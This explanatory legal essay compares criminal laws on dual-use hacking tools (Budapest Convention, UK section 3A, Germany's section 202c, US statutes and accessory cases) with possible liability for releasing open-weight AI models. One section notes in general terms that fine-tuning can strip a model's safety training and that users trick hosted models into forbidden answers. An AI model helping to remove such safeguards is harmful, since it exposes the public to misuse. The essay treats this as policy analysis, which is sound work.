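# Liability for releasing capable AI models, compared with laws on dual-use hacking tools

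## What do hacking-tool laws forbid, and why compare them with AI releases?

Hacking-tool laws criminalise making, supplying, obtaining or possessing software that can break into computers, disrupt them or intercept their data. Ordinary hacking laws punish acts such as gaining unauthorised access to a bank's server, but hacking-tool laws can apply before any attack takes place. Someone who writes a break-in program and posts it on a website may commit a separate crime, a tool offence, even if nobody ever runs the program against a real target.

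Much of the software in question is dual-use, meaning that it has both lawful and criminal uses, and often the same function serves both. Companies hire specialists to run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on the companies' own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. These specialists use many of the same programs as criminals. A legislature that wants to keep these programs from criminals must therefore decide how to treat people who download them for lawful reasons. AI now raises a similar problem, because some developers publish capable models that anyone can download and alter. Tool offences are an imperfect precedent for deciding how far the developer should be liable when someone else alters a model for a criminal purpose.

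### Why legislators punish supply before any attack

Criminal law usually deals with helpers through accessory liability, under which a person who knowingly helps a burglar shares the guilt for the burglary. Normally, the burglary has to happen for the helper to be liable. The German government described this gap in its bill for a hacking-tool offence, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines … Strafrechtsänderungsgesetzes zur Bekämpfung der Computerkriminalität* (2006). Supplying a break-in program already counted as aiding a crime if the recipient went on to use it. If the recipient did not, the supplier had only attempted to aid, which German law did not punish. The government thought this gave too little weight to the danger of the supply itself.

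Attackers are also hard to catch. They often work across borders, as the German government noted, which makes their offences difficult to trace, and they exploit differences between legal systems to escape prosecution. Anyone can download the tools more or less anonymously and use them fairly easily. Prosecutors who cannot reach a tool's many users around the world may still be able to reach the person who supplied it.

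The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) includes the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, and its explanatory report. According to the report, intruders' need for tools may create a kind of black market, so criminal law should step in "at the source". The British government's explanatory notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006* (2006) likewise cite a "ready and growing market" in hacker tools and their increasing use in organised crime.

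The Budapest drafters cited a 1929 treaty against counterfeit currency as a precedent. Plates for printing banknotes have hardly any honest use outside a mint, so banning them barely affects honest people, but banning a program that network administrators run every morning would seriously disrupt their work. The case for punishing supply therefore weakens as the share of lawful users rises, and much of the drafting of tool offences tries to address this problem.

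### The parts of a tool offence

Nmap is a free network scanner that probes a range of network addresses and reports which machines answer and which services they run. An administrator can use it to find a forgotten server, and an intruder can use the same output to choose what to attack. Whether a programmer commits a tool offence by putting a copy on a public website depends on four elements: the object, the act, the mental element and any exemption.

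The object test determines which software the offence covers. The Budapest Convention limits it to programs made primarily for committing computer crimes, and its drafters expected that limit alone to exclude dual-use software in most cases. Nmap would very probably fall outside the offence. British law has no comparable limit. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act applies to any "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form, so both Nmap and a spreadsheet count as articles. Germany wrote its own test, based on the program's purpose, which its Constitutional Court later had to interpret.

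The act is what the accused did with the software, whether or not money changed hands. The Budapest drafters used "making available" to mean placing a tool online for others, and they intended it to cover even someone who compiles links to such tools. A programmer who posts nmap for free has therefore performed the act. Laws differ more in how they treat people who obtain or possess tools. The Budapest offence includes possession with criminal intent, but Germany opted out of that part. The European Union's 2013 rules, in the article *Tools used for committing offences*, also leave out mere possession. The British section punishes a person who obtains a tool for criminal use.

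The mental element of an offence is what the accused must have intended, known or believed. Under the Budapest Convention, the programmer must intend the software to be used for a computer crime. Someone who publishes a scanner for administrators, knowing that a few downloaders will misuse it, does not have that intention. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act also contains an offence based on intent, but a supplier can also be guilty for "believing that it is likely to be used" in an offence. That wording might worry programmers who know that some people download tools such as nmap to commit crimes.

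The Budapest Convention expressly exempts the authorised testing and protection of computers, but Section 3A has no such exemption. In Virus Bulletin (2006), a publication on malicious software, the consultant John Hawes reported complaints that the law made no provision for legitimate use of nmap or password crackers. Malcolm Hutty of the London Internet Exchange warned in Police Professional's *Cybercrime law could adversely affect security professionals* that the amendments could prohibit "any form of download tool". Hutty's warning does not hold for downloaders under the section now in force, because a person who obtains nmap commits an offence only if they have a criminal aim. The worry about suppliers was better founded, because they can be guilty based on what they believe other people will do with a tool.

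A country can define one of these elements broadly if it relies on another to limit the offence. The Budapest Convention limits which tools are covered and also requires intent. British law does not limit which tools are covered and relies almost entirely on the supplier's state of mind, so whether a given copy of nmap involves a crime depends on who supplied it and what that person had in mind.

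### The spread of the laws since 2001

The Budapest Convention came into force in July 2004. Members of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation wider than the EU, negotiated it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). China, India and Russia have not joined, as Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) point out in *From Budapest to Hanoi*. Even among the parties, the law is not uniform, because any of them may opt out of the whole tool offence except the part on supplying passwords and access codes.

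Britain and Germany legislated within about a year of each other. The British Parliament added section 3A in 2006. It took effect in Scotland on 1 October 2007, under *The Police and Justice Act 2006 (Commencement) (Scotland) Order 2007* (2007), and in England and Wales on 1 October 2008, according to Inner Temple Library's *UK cybercrime overhaul finally comes into effect* (2008). Germany added section 202c to its criminal code through a law of 7 August 2007, which took effect on 11 August, according to the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) in its decision on the section.

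The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) then required all member states except Denmark to punish the supply of such tools, at least in cases that are not minor. According to its preamble, the directive requires direct intent because even a program particularly suitable for an attack may have been made for a legitimate purpose.

The newest instrument began as a draft United Nations convention that Russia circulated in 2017. Two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to open negotiations, with the United States and Europe against, and it adopted the finished treaty on 24 December 2024. Although countries disagreed over the rest of the treaty, the tool offence in Article 11 follows the Budapest model very closely, including the protection for authorised testing (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against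 Cybercrime*, 2025).

According to the United Nations, 71 states and the EU signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi in October 2025. The number of signatory countries has since risen to 96, not including the United States, as Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. By early December 2026 only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, according to a Dutch government register, Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Azerbaijan has already used the treaty's opt-out, and will treat minor cases involving hacking tools as lesser violations and reserve criminal liability for those that cause serious harm.

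The talks on a possible supplementary protocol now include AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Russian draft that covers the criminal use of AI. A Chinese proposal would make providers of technical support, among others, potentially liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the intent that Article 11 requires. The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and the United Kingdom first wants evidence of a gap in existing treaties. Anjum and Abdalla also urge caution, arguing that the convention's technology-neutral wording can already apply to offences committed with AI.

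### What it means to release a model's weights

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer trains the model by running many examples through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The weights then contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them doesn't need to repeat the expensive training.

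Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on a private machine or rented hardware. *AI Model Weights*, a background paper from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), presents the privacy of running a model this way as an advantage in fields such as healthcare and finance, where users may not want to give their data to an outside company. It also means that the base developer, who trained the model and first released it, can no longer monitor what people do with it.

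Such a model is open-weight, which is not quite the same as open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many "open" releases come without the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. This takes much less money, computing power and expertise than the original training. A modifier might fine-tune a model to handle a language that the base developer neglected.

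A modifier can also fine-tune away the model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should make it refuse harmful requests. Filters that run on a company's servers are not included with the weights, and further training can undo the refusals that earlier training put in. Some people remove safeguards on purpose and pass the altered model on. It also happens by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. Users also trick models kept on a company's servers into giving forbidden answers, and customers can abuse the fine-tuning services that some companies offer. In these cases, though, the company still holds the model and can respond.

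A developer cannot take back model weights once it has released them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models, can delete its own copy, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep sharing it by other means. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls the distribution. Licence terms give the developer only weak control. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The largest models are somewhat easier to control because they tend to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA suggests that legal measures such as takedown requests depend partly on this. Such measures can do little about a model that fits on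 a desktop computer. Most precautions that the law might require of the base developer therefore have to come before release.

### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

With both hacking tools and AI models, one person publishes something useful and a stranger uses it to commit a crime. Legislators have targeted suppliers of hacking tools because the eventual offender may be anonymous and abroad, and because a single upload can serve any number of people. Both reasons also apply to AI models. The reason for hesitating applies too, since most people who download an open-weight model, like most people who download nmap, presumably have no crime in mind. Both kinds of release are also irreversible, because nobody can recall a network scanner or an open-weight model from the internet.

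NTIA uses "marginal risk" to mean the danger that open weights add to what closed models and older technologies already make possible. The idea would apply equally well to hacking tools. Another scanner adds little risk because many already exist, but a model with abilities that no earlier release had could add a great deal. NTIA concedes that the evidence needed to judge this may be available only after the release.

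The first weakness in the comparison is that language models are much more general than hacking tools. A scanner does one job, while a language model drafts letters, translates, writes software and explains how things work, and its developer could not list in advance all the uses people will find for it. Object tests classify a program by its purpose, and a general model has almost no particular purpose. The Budapest drafters used that test to protect dual-use software from prosecution, but a general model may pass it easily and still help a criminal more than many programs that fail.

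Modification after release causes a different difficulty. A hacking tool generally works as released, but a model with safeguards may be of little use to a particular criminal until someone fine-tunes it, and that person may be neither the base developer nor the criminal. Skill, knowledge and intention are then spread over people who have never met. One can argue that the modifier's choice breaks the link to the base developer, or that the developer should have foreseen it, since it is well known that safeguards can be removed. Developers of hacking tools seldom face that argument, because few of them release a program with its most dangerous functions locked.

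## When does software count as a hacking tool?

Countries define hacking tools differently. Under some laws, the answer depends on why the developer wrote the program. Under others, it depends on what the program is useful for or how the seller advertises it. British law hardly distinguishes hacking tools from other software. Most of these tests count a banking trojan as a hacking tool but not the network scanner nmap. A banking trojan is a malicious program that a criminal disguises as something harmless so that people will install it, and that then captures their login details when they visit their bank's website. The tests separate the two programs for different reasons, and those reasons determine how each test classifies the many programs in between.

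### Why the Budapest drafters chose "primarily"

The Budapest Convention covers a program that someone "designed or adapted primarily" to commit the treaty's offences of illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters debated this wording at length and rejected both a narrower and a broader version.

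The narrower version covered only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime, so it excluded dual-use software. The drafters feared that this version would create "insurmountable difficulties of proof" and make the offence almost unusable. Albrecht (2014), in *Die Kriminalisierung von Dual-Use-Software*, a German study of tool offences, explains the problem with a similar proposal about counterfeiting equipment, under which a suspect would only have to name one other use for the device. For example, a seller of banking trojans could point out that antivirus companies need samples to study.

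The broader version covered every device, even those sold lawfully, so liability depended entirely on the accused's intent. The drafters dismissed it, remarking that the law on counterfeit money had not taken this approach either. Albrecht finds no further explanation in the report and notes that Germany's counterfeiting law does take this approach, since it covers any program suitable for forging money.

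The compromise was to cover devices "objectively" designed or adapted mainly for crime. This usually excludes dual-use software, because a possible criminal use is not enough. For example, Nmap's developers wrote it to map networks, even though intruders find those maps useful too. The drafters said "usually" because a program written mainly for break-ins is still a hacking tool, even if an administrator later finds a good use for it. A program written for lawful use can also become a hacking tool if someone adapts it for crime.

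Albrecht argues that "primarily" may exclude more than the drafters intended. A developer whose criminal and lawful aims are equal has no primary criminal purpose. Neither does one who writes an attack program for one occasion and later posts it online without a settled idea of what others should do with it. The second gap may well be larger, because people often publish code without deciding what it is for.

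### Germany's "purpose" and the doubts about it

Germany's Section 202c covers computer programs "whose purpose is" the commission of certain computer crimes, and it leaves out the word "primarily". The German parliament has used the same wording for software that serves computer fraud and software that tampers with vehicle odometers.

The government's explanation of the bill did not make the phrase much clearer. According to the Constitutional Court's decision on the section, *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the government first said that crime need not be a program's only purpose, as long as it was one of them. Taken literally, that could include a good deal of dual-use software. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, found the offence very broad and asked whether it gave enough protection to people who test computer security in good faith. The government kept its wording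 but explained it more narrowly, saying that the section did not cover a program that became a criminal's tool or a legitimate one only through the way someone used it.

Several experts were still worried when the Bundestag's legal affairs committee heard them on 21 March 2007. In the record of the hearing, *Protokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2007), the law professor Georg Borges gives the example of password scanners, which network administrators routinely use to find weak passwords and criminals can use to steal passwords. Borges wanted the section to cover only software that mainly serves crime. Erich Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, also found the offence too broad and preferred to narrow it through the object test, because intent is hard to prove.

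Michael Bruns, a federal prosecutor, doubted that any test based on the software alone could work. He told the Bundestag committee that a car has the same technical purpose whether someone drives it to a holiday resort or to a bank robbery. Likewise, the objective purpose of a piece of software is just its function. Bruns still supported the bill because prosecutors would also have to prove what the maker or user had in mind.

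Michael Hange, vice-president of the federal agency for information security, called the fears unfounded, citing the government's statement that the section covered only programs with an illegal use built into them. Felix Lindner, who ran a security company, wanted parliament to use the treaty's opt-out and delete the software part of the section. Hange described the government's intent correctly, but the section did not mention dual-use software, and a security company reading it in 2007 could not know whether the courts would follow the government's explanation.

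The committee recommended the bill without changes but tried to settle the meaning of "purpose" in its report. It wrote that courts should read the word in line with the Budapest Convention, so that the section would apply only to programs made primarily for the listed crimes, not to programs merely suitable for them. This brought back the idea of "primarily" in the report, but the bill's text still lacked it.

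### Three complaints to the Constitutional Court

Three people soon challenged the new section before the Constitutional Court. Each had a different reason to handle software that criminals also use.

One complainant managed a company that carried out penetration tests, always on the instructions of the system's owner. Its staff used analysis programs that were equally useful to administrators and intruders, as well as programs from anonymous hacker forums that were probably written for illegal break-ins. The manager argued that the company needed both kinds of program to do its work, and that the section therefore violated the freedom to practise an occupation.

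Another was a computer science professor in Berlin who taught students to use security analysis tools, including nmap. The professor distributed the programs on disk or through a personal website, where strangers could also download them. Some were freely available elsewhere, and the professor had written or modified others. The professor told students not to attack other people's computers, but assumed that a small share did so anyway, and the professor had heard of actual cases. The professor argued that the choice was to stop teaching the material, which would breach the duties of the post, or to risk prosecution.

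The third complainant used the free operating system Linux and freely available programs such as nmap, and feared that merely installing them might be a crime.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht joined the three cases and on 18 May 2009 declined to hear them. German law allows a person to challenge a statute directly only if it affects that person personally, presently and immediately. A risk of punishment can be enough if a court could plausibly read the offence as covering the person's conduct. The judges therefore had to work out what section 202c covered to decide whether the complaints were admissible. They concluded that it covered nothing the three had described, so the complainants did not face a risk of punishment under it and their complaints were inadmissible.

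### Why suitability is not purpose

The court's main conclusion was that a program does not fall under section 202c just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The court began with the ordinary meaning of "purpose", which the dictionaries it consulted define as something a person wants to achieve by acting. Suitability is different because a thing can be suitable for a use nobody intended.

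Other parts of the criminal code supported this reading. The offence of preparing to counterfeit money expressly refers to equipment that is suitable for forgery, so parliament knew how to write a suitability test when it wanted one. Legal commentators had narrowed even that test, and argued that it did not include a high-quality colour copier just because someone could copy banknotes with it. The court inferred that "purpose" in section 202c must be narrower still. (Albrecht disagrees about the copier and thinks that if it can produce a convincing banknote, it is suitable for forgery.)

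The court also relied on the bill's history, including the government's reply to the Bundesrat and the committee's report. It rejected the view, which Borges and others had put to the committee, that the section covered dual-use tools in general. The German constitution does not allow courts to punish people beyond the wording of a criminal statute, and the judges held that a suitability test would do that. The ruling protected users of dual-use software much more firmly than the committee's report had, because it made the narrow reading a constitutional requirement.

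Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided that the developer's purpose counts, largely because the Budapest Convention refers to how a program is designed or adapted. Under the court's test, someone must have developed or modified the program intending it to be used for the listed crimes, and there must be outward evidence of that intention. The evidence may be the way the program is built, or sales and advertising by the manufacturer that are clearly aimed at illegal use. The court left the details to the ordinary criminal courts.

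Because the criminal intention must show in outward signs, a developer's secret hopes of criminal use do not make an ordinary network tool illegal, and claiming good intentions is not enough to make an obvious attack program legal. The test is still hard to apply to a program with mixed aims. The court quoted the committee's "primarily" with approval, but did not specify in its own formula how dominant the criminal intention must be.

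The test was easy to apply to nmap. The professor and the Linux user had shown only that someone could use the program for crime. They had not suggested that its developers had criminal intentions or pointed to any outward sign of such intentions. The professor's own term, "security analysis tools", suggested a legitimate purpose.

The court treated the programs from hacker forums differently. Given where they came from and how their authors distributed them, it was willing to assume that the authors had written them for crime and that their features showed this. The programs therefore counted as hacking tools under the object test, even when a penetration tester used them. The manager avoided liability only because the company was not preparing a crime, which concerns the mental element.

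### Do programs have a purpose at all?

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that the test was mistaken because nobody can assign a program one clear purpose. In practice, it argued, the purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses the program. Programs that typically help prepare an attack often have legitimate uses too, and defenders need to possess malicious software to study it. The German Informatics Society, which represents computer scientists, also told the court that the test was mistaken, because computer science offers no way to define a program's purpose. People can misuse software written with good intentions and use attack software to test security.

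The court did not answer this objection directly, but its definition implies an answer. If a purpose is something a person wants to achieve, the organisations are right that software has none of its own. Its developer does, though, and a court can look for evidence of it. Bruns's car has no criminal purpose on the way to the bank, but an engineer who builds a car with hidden compartments and sells it to smugglers does, and the compartments and the sales pitch are evidence of it. The objection is therefore strong against a law that bases purpose on a program's functions alone, and weaker against one that bases it on the developer's aims.

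Albrecht accepts that objects have no purposes of their own but thinks the court's solution creates a new problem. A purpose links an object to a person and that person's action, so a legislature has to decide whether the purpose that counts is the original developer's, a dealer's or the final user's. Once the court had chosen the developer, a program's legal status depended on something that might have happened years earlier, and later owners could not change that status without altering the program.

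According to Albrecht, whether software counts as a hacking tool depends on what its author was trying to do. Suppose two people independently write rootkits, programs that conceal an intruder's presence on a computer. One writes for criminals and the other for penetration testers, but the two programs do exactly the same things. Albrecht calls the first program "tainted", and it remains a hacking tool whoever owns it. The second is "untainted", and even someone who passes it on with criminal intentions does not commit the tool offence. Because the test depends on the author's aim, Albrecht adds, a program can count as tainted even if it never worked.

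This criticism identifies a real oddity, but how much it matters in practice depends on what else the law punishes. As Albrecht acknowledges, someone who gives untainted software to a person planning to break into computer systems can still be guilty of aiding the break-in, once the planned crime is definite enough. Those who escape punishment are mainly people who distribute ordinary security tools in the vague hope that somebody will misuse them. Leaving them unpunished may be reasonable, because it lets everyone else install nmap without worry.

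A deeper difficulty is that an object test can handle only one of the two meanings of "dual-use". A program may have several functions, some harmless and some harmful, and the test can weigh these against one another. But a single harmful function may also have lawful uses, and inspecting the program cannot settle whether a given use is lawful. Albrecht points out that computer crimes consist largely of ordinary operations such as reading, changing and deleting data. These become crimes when the person lacks permission, and a programmer cannot write permission into the code. Even the most destructive software also has regular lawful uses, because a tester can cheaply copy a computer system and attack the copy without hurting anyone. This is rarely possible with weapons or poisons.

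Albrecht would replace the purpose test with a test of direct suitability. A program would count if someone could use it directly to carry out the crime or a functional part of the crime. The word "directly" would exclude Windows, which only runs the attack program and does not itself break into anything. Albrecht thinks this test would be clearer, because it is easier to find out what a program does than what its author wanted. It would also prevent criminals from avoiding the offence by choosing software with a respectable origin.

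The drawback is that the offence could apply to many ordinary security tools. A password cracker would almost certainly qualify, but Nmap might not, since scanning a network usually comes before the break-in rather than being part of it. Albrecht accepts this breadth because the proposal would also require intent that someone use the program to commit a crime. The breadth would be tolerable for security professionals only if courts applied the intent requirement strictly.

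### American tests of usefulness, commerce and marketing

Two American statutes show other ways to write an object test, though neither is a general law on hacking tools. The federal wiretap law, 18 U.S.C. § 2512, covers devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Like the Budapest Convention's test, this one requires comparing a device's lawful and unlawful uses. But it depends on what the design is useful for, and the designer's intentions are at most indirect evidence of that.

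This is close to the "special suitability" that the German court rejected as a test of purpose. A developer who sincerely wants people to use a hidden recording program only with permission might escape the German object test, but the American test could still apply if the program's concealment made it useful mainly for secret recording. The American test depends largely on the word "surreptitious". A baby monitor and a microphone hidden in a pen both transmit sound from another room, but only the pen's design is useful mainly because nobody notices it.

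Section 1201 of title 17, part of the copyright law, concerns technology for getting around digital locks on films, music, software and other works. It contains three alternative tests, and a product that meets any one of them is covered:

- someone "primarily designed or produced" it to circumvent the lock;
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention;
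- the supplier, or someone acting together with the supplier and with the supplier's knowledge, markets it for circumvention.

The design test resembles the one in the Budapest Convention and is open to the same criticisms. The commercial test depends on the market for the product, so it can account for lawful uses that the designer never expected. If enough businesses adopt a former attack tool for security testing, it may stop meeting this test, whereas under the German decision its origin would still count against it. The commercial test suits free and experimental software less well. Nmap is free, but companies use it in their daily business, which presumably counts as commercially significant. A program that an honest researcher writes to demonstrate one security flaw may have no commercial use.

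The marketing test avoids the puzzle about a program's inherent purpose, because a court can read the program's public advertisements. Albrecht examines a similar test in the European Union's 2001 copyright directive and finds it less simple than it looks. One company advertised its program AnyDVD as removing a form of copy protection. Read literally, the directive's test is whether the aim of the advertising is circumvention, but the company's aim is to sell the program, and it may not care what customers do with it.

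If courts look at the content of the advertisement instead, a stranger who promotes a security product as a tool for crime could bring it within the directive's ban, because the directive does not require the advertising to come from any particular person. The American text largely avoids this problem by requiring a link between the supplier and whoever markets the product. The German court's version also concerns the manufacturer's own advertising. Requiring a link to the supplier matters a great deal for developers who release free software, because they cannot control what people write about it on forums.

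### Britain's "any article"

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act covers making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offences. It has no test for which software counts as an article, because the term includes every program and all electronic data. A list of stolen passwords is an article, and so is a text file that explains how to exploit a security flaw. Physical equipment can count as well, because the definition says only that the term "includes" programs and data.

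The British Parliament chose the broad version that the Budapest drafters had rejected. This has some advantages. A British court does not need to determine what an anonymous programmer intended, weigh a program's good and bad uses, or decide whether software can have a purpose. The Chaos Computer Club's objection does not apply to section 3A, and Albrecht's two identical rootkits have the same legal status. A criminal also gains no legal advantage by choosing a tool with a respectable origin.

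The disadvantage of the British approach is that no program is exempt in itself. Since the 2009 decision, a German who installs nmap can say that the program falls outside the offence, regardless of what they planned to do with it. A British user has to rely on having no criminal aim, and a British supplier's liability also depends on what they believe about other people's aims.

Germany's counterfeiting law, as Albrecht describes it, covers software that writes customer data onto blank payment cards. Card companies need this software, but a forger could use it to make false cards. The only thing that separates the company's employees from the forger under the law is whether they are preparing a crime. That may be acceptable for a specialised product with few users, but Section 3A extends the same approach to all software, including programs that almost every office uses.

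### The scanner and the trojan under each law

The copyright statute would not normally apply to nmap or a banking trojan, since neither is designed to break the digital locks on films or music. The table shows how the statute's tests would work if a legislature rewrote them for computer break-ins.

| Law | What decides | Nmap | Banking trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Main purpose of the design or adaptation | Very probably outside | Covered |
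| Germany, section 202c | Developer's criminal intention, with outward signs of it | Outside | Covered |
| US wiretap law, section 2512 | Whether the design is mainly useful for secret interception | Outside | Probably covered |
| US copyright law, section 1201, by analogy | Design, commercial use or marketing | Outside | Covered |
| UK, section 3A | No limit on the object | Covered | Covered |

The trojan counts as a hacking tool under every test that looks at design. It hides from the computer's owner, captures login details and sends them to a stranger, and a criminal forum is the obvious place to sell it. The wiretap law is the least certain to apply, because the trojan must intercept communications, for example by capturing what the victim sends to the bank. A court must also accept that software can be a "device", which became an issue in the Hutchins prosecution. Nmap does not meet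 the wiretap test, because it reads replies to probes it sent itself.

Suppose a bank hires a penetration tester, who buys the trojan on a forum to see whether the bank's defences can stop it. The trojan is still a hacking tool under German law, because the tester's purpose does not change the author's intention, and it is still one under the Budapest Convention. The tester must rely on another part of the law for protection, such as the mental element or the treaty's exemption for authorised testing.

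Suppose a dealer advertises an unmodified copy of nmap on a criminal forum as the ideal way to choose victims. Under the German decision, the program probably remains outside the offence, since the dealer neither developed nor modified it and the manufacturer's own marketing is innocent. The Budapest test leads to the same result because nobody designed or adapted the program for crime. A marketing test like the one in section 1201 would cover the dealer's copy without affecting others. In Britain, nmap already counts as an "article" before the dealer advertises it, and the advertisement would be strong evidence of what the dealer intended or believed.

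## What must the maker or supplier have known or intended?

A programmer who posts a free password cracker for network administrators can be fairly sure a few downloaders will try it on other people's accounts. The programmer does not know who they are or whom they will attack, and may strongly disapprove. If the law covers the program, the programmer's guilt depends on the state of mind the law requires. Some laws punish only suppliers who want a crime to happen. Others extend to suppliers who know of a crime and have a stake in it, who believe one is likely, or who foresee one and supply the tool anyway. The hardest cases involve suppliers who expect some users to commit crimes but know nothing about any particular crime.

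### Wanting someone to commit the crime

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, which the Bundesverfassungsgericht quotes in its 2009 decision, requires that the supplier act intentionally and intend the tool to be used for one of the treaty's computer crimes. Someone who uploads a banking trojan by mistake does not meet the first requirement. A lecturer who gives the same trojan to students to take apart meets only the first.

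The first subsection of Britain's section 3A, the offence based on intent, works in much the same way. According to *Computer misuse offences*, the supplier need only intend the article to assist an offence, so a program that finds a weak server can count even if it doesn't break in. The maximum sentence is two years.

Neither text requires the supplier to know who will commit the crime. A person who posts a trojan hoping someone will use it to empty bank accounts has the necessary intent, even with no particular victim or thief in mind.

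A purpose requirement is weak because suppliers seldom state a criminal purpose. A seller who says nothing and takes the money may only be indifferent to what customers do, which would not meet the requirement.

### Knowledge and a stake in the crime

The American statutes on interception devices and digital locks cover only certain products. For other software, prosecutors may have to rely on general laws against helping criminals, such as those on accessory liability (called aiding and abetting in the United States) and conspiracy (agreeing to commit a crime). Courts developed much of this law in cases about sellers of ordinary goods and services who knew their customers were using them to commit crimes.

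In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of five traders who sold sugar, yeast and cans. Some of these goods ended up at illegal stills around Utica, New York, and prosecutors charged the traders and 63 other people with conspiring to run 22 stills. Some of the traders probably knew what their goods were for. One had refused to give a distiller credit because the distiller's business was "too risky".

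The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court that the traders were not conspirators, but for a narrow reason. People cannot join a conspiracy they do not know about, and a seller can know that a customer distils illegally without knowing that the customer has agreed with others to do so. The prosecutors had not charged the traders with aiding the distilling itself, so the Court did not decide whether a seller who knows about the distilling is an accessory to it.

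A federal appeals court had taken a stricter view that year in *Backun v. United States*. According to the text on vLex, Backun sold stolen goods to Zucker, knowing that Zucker would carry them into another state, which was a federal crime. The court held that Backun contributed to the crime by making the sale and was guilty as an accessory.

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a mail-order drug company had conspired with one of its customers, John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939, Direct Sales was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for 400 average doses a day. The company had promoted bulk orders with 50 percent discounts, and it kept supplying Tate after the Bureau of Narcotics warned that convicted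 doctors were using the company as a source.

The Court compared morphine to machine guns and sugar to hunting rifles, because the normal private buyers of machine guns are gangsters rather than hunters. A seller can therefore infer much more about a buyer's plans from a large order for a restricted and dangerous product than from a large order for sugar. Encouraging such orders is also better evidence that the seller means to further the crime. Direct Sales had a "stake in the venture", because it knew that its profits from Tate depended on his illegal trade. In a footnote, however, the Court left fairly broad latitude for sellers who know of a buyer's wrongdoing but do nothing to stimulate the purchases.

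One could compare a password cracker to sugar and a banking trojan to machine guns. The comparison is imperfect because the Court relied partly on the order forms and registration rules that already applied to morphine, and a programmer who posts software usually has no such rules to follow.

*People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California Court of Appeal decision, gives a more general account of when knowledge amounts to intent. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service. He admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes, and told police there were nine or ten. Prosecutors argued that he must have intended to help them because he knew and kept serving them. The court accepted that he knew, but not that he intended to further their business.

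The court said it could infer intent from a supplier's knowledge if the supplier had a special interest in the crime. Evidence of that interest would include charging criminals inflated prices, selling something with no lawful use (such as marked cards for a casino), selling far more than any lawful demand, or depending heavily on criminal customers. Lauria charged his ordinary rates for an ordinary service, and the prosecution had not shown that he did an unusual amount of business with prostitutes.

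Knowledge alone might still establish intent if the crime is serious. The court's examples included an answering service that knowingly takes calls about a ransom, and a petrol seller who knows that the buyer is making firebombs. Lauria's knowledge did not establish intent because prostitution was a misdemeanour, the less serious class of American crime. The court left open whether knowledge would be enough for every felony. Someone who knowingly supplies a program for shutting down a hospital's network therefore faces much more legal risk than someone who knowingly helps a customer with a trivial offence.

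The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) restates the federal rule that an accessory must do something to further the crime and must intend to facilitate it. Justus Rosemond had taken part in a marijuana sale at which somebody fired a gun. The Court held that a person who actively takes part in a criminal scheme while knowing its full extent intends the whole scheme, whether they take part "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding".

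A shopkeeper is not a participant in that sense. In a footnote to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court mentions the owner of a gun store who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". It declined to say what facts would make the owner an accessory, so the liability of such sellers was still unsettled more than seventy years after *Falcone*. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in part, noted that some of the Court's earlier cases require purpose while others seem to accept knowledge.

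In all these cases, the supplier dealt with identifiable customers. Direct Sales had years of orders from Tate, and Lauria knew one of the prostitutes personally. None of the decisions makes a supplier guilty just for expecting that someone in a large population will commit a crime.

### Believing that a crime is likely

Section 3A(2) applies to a person who supplies or offers an article believing that someone is likely to use it in an offence. The supplier needs neither a criminal aim nor a stake in the offence. The subsection does not cover making an article, so a programmer who writes an attack program that would obviously appeal to criminals does not commit this offence by keeping it on a private computer. The programmer can commit it by offering the program to others while believing that someone is likely to use it in an offence.

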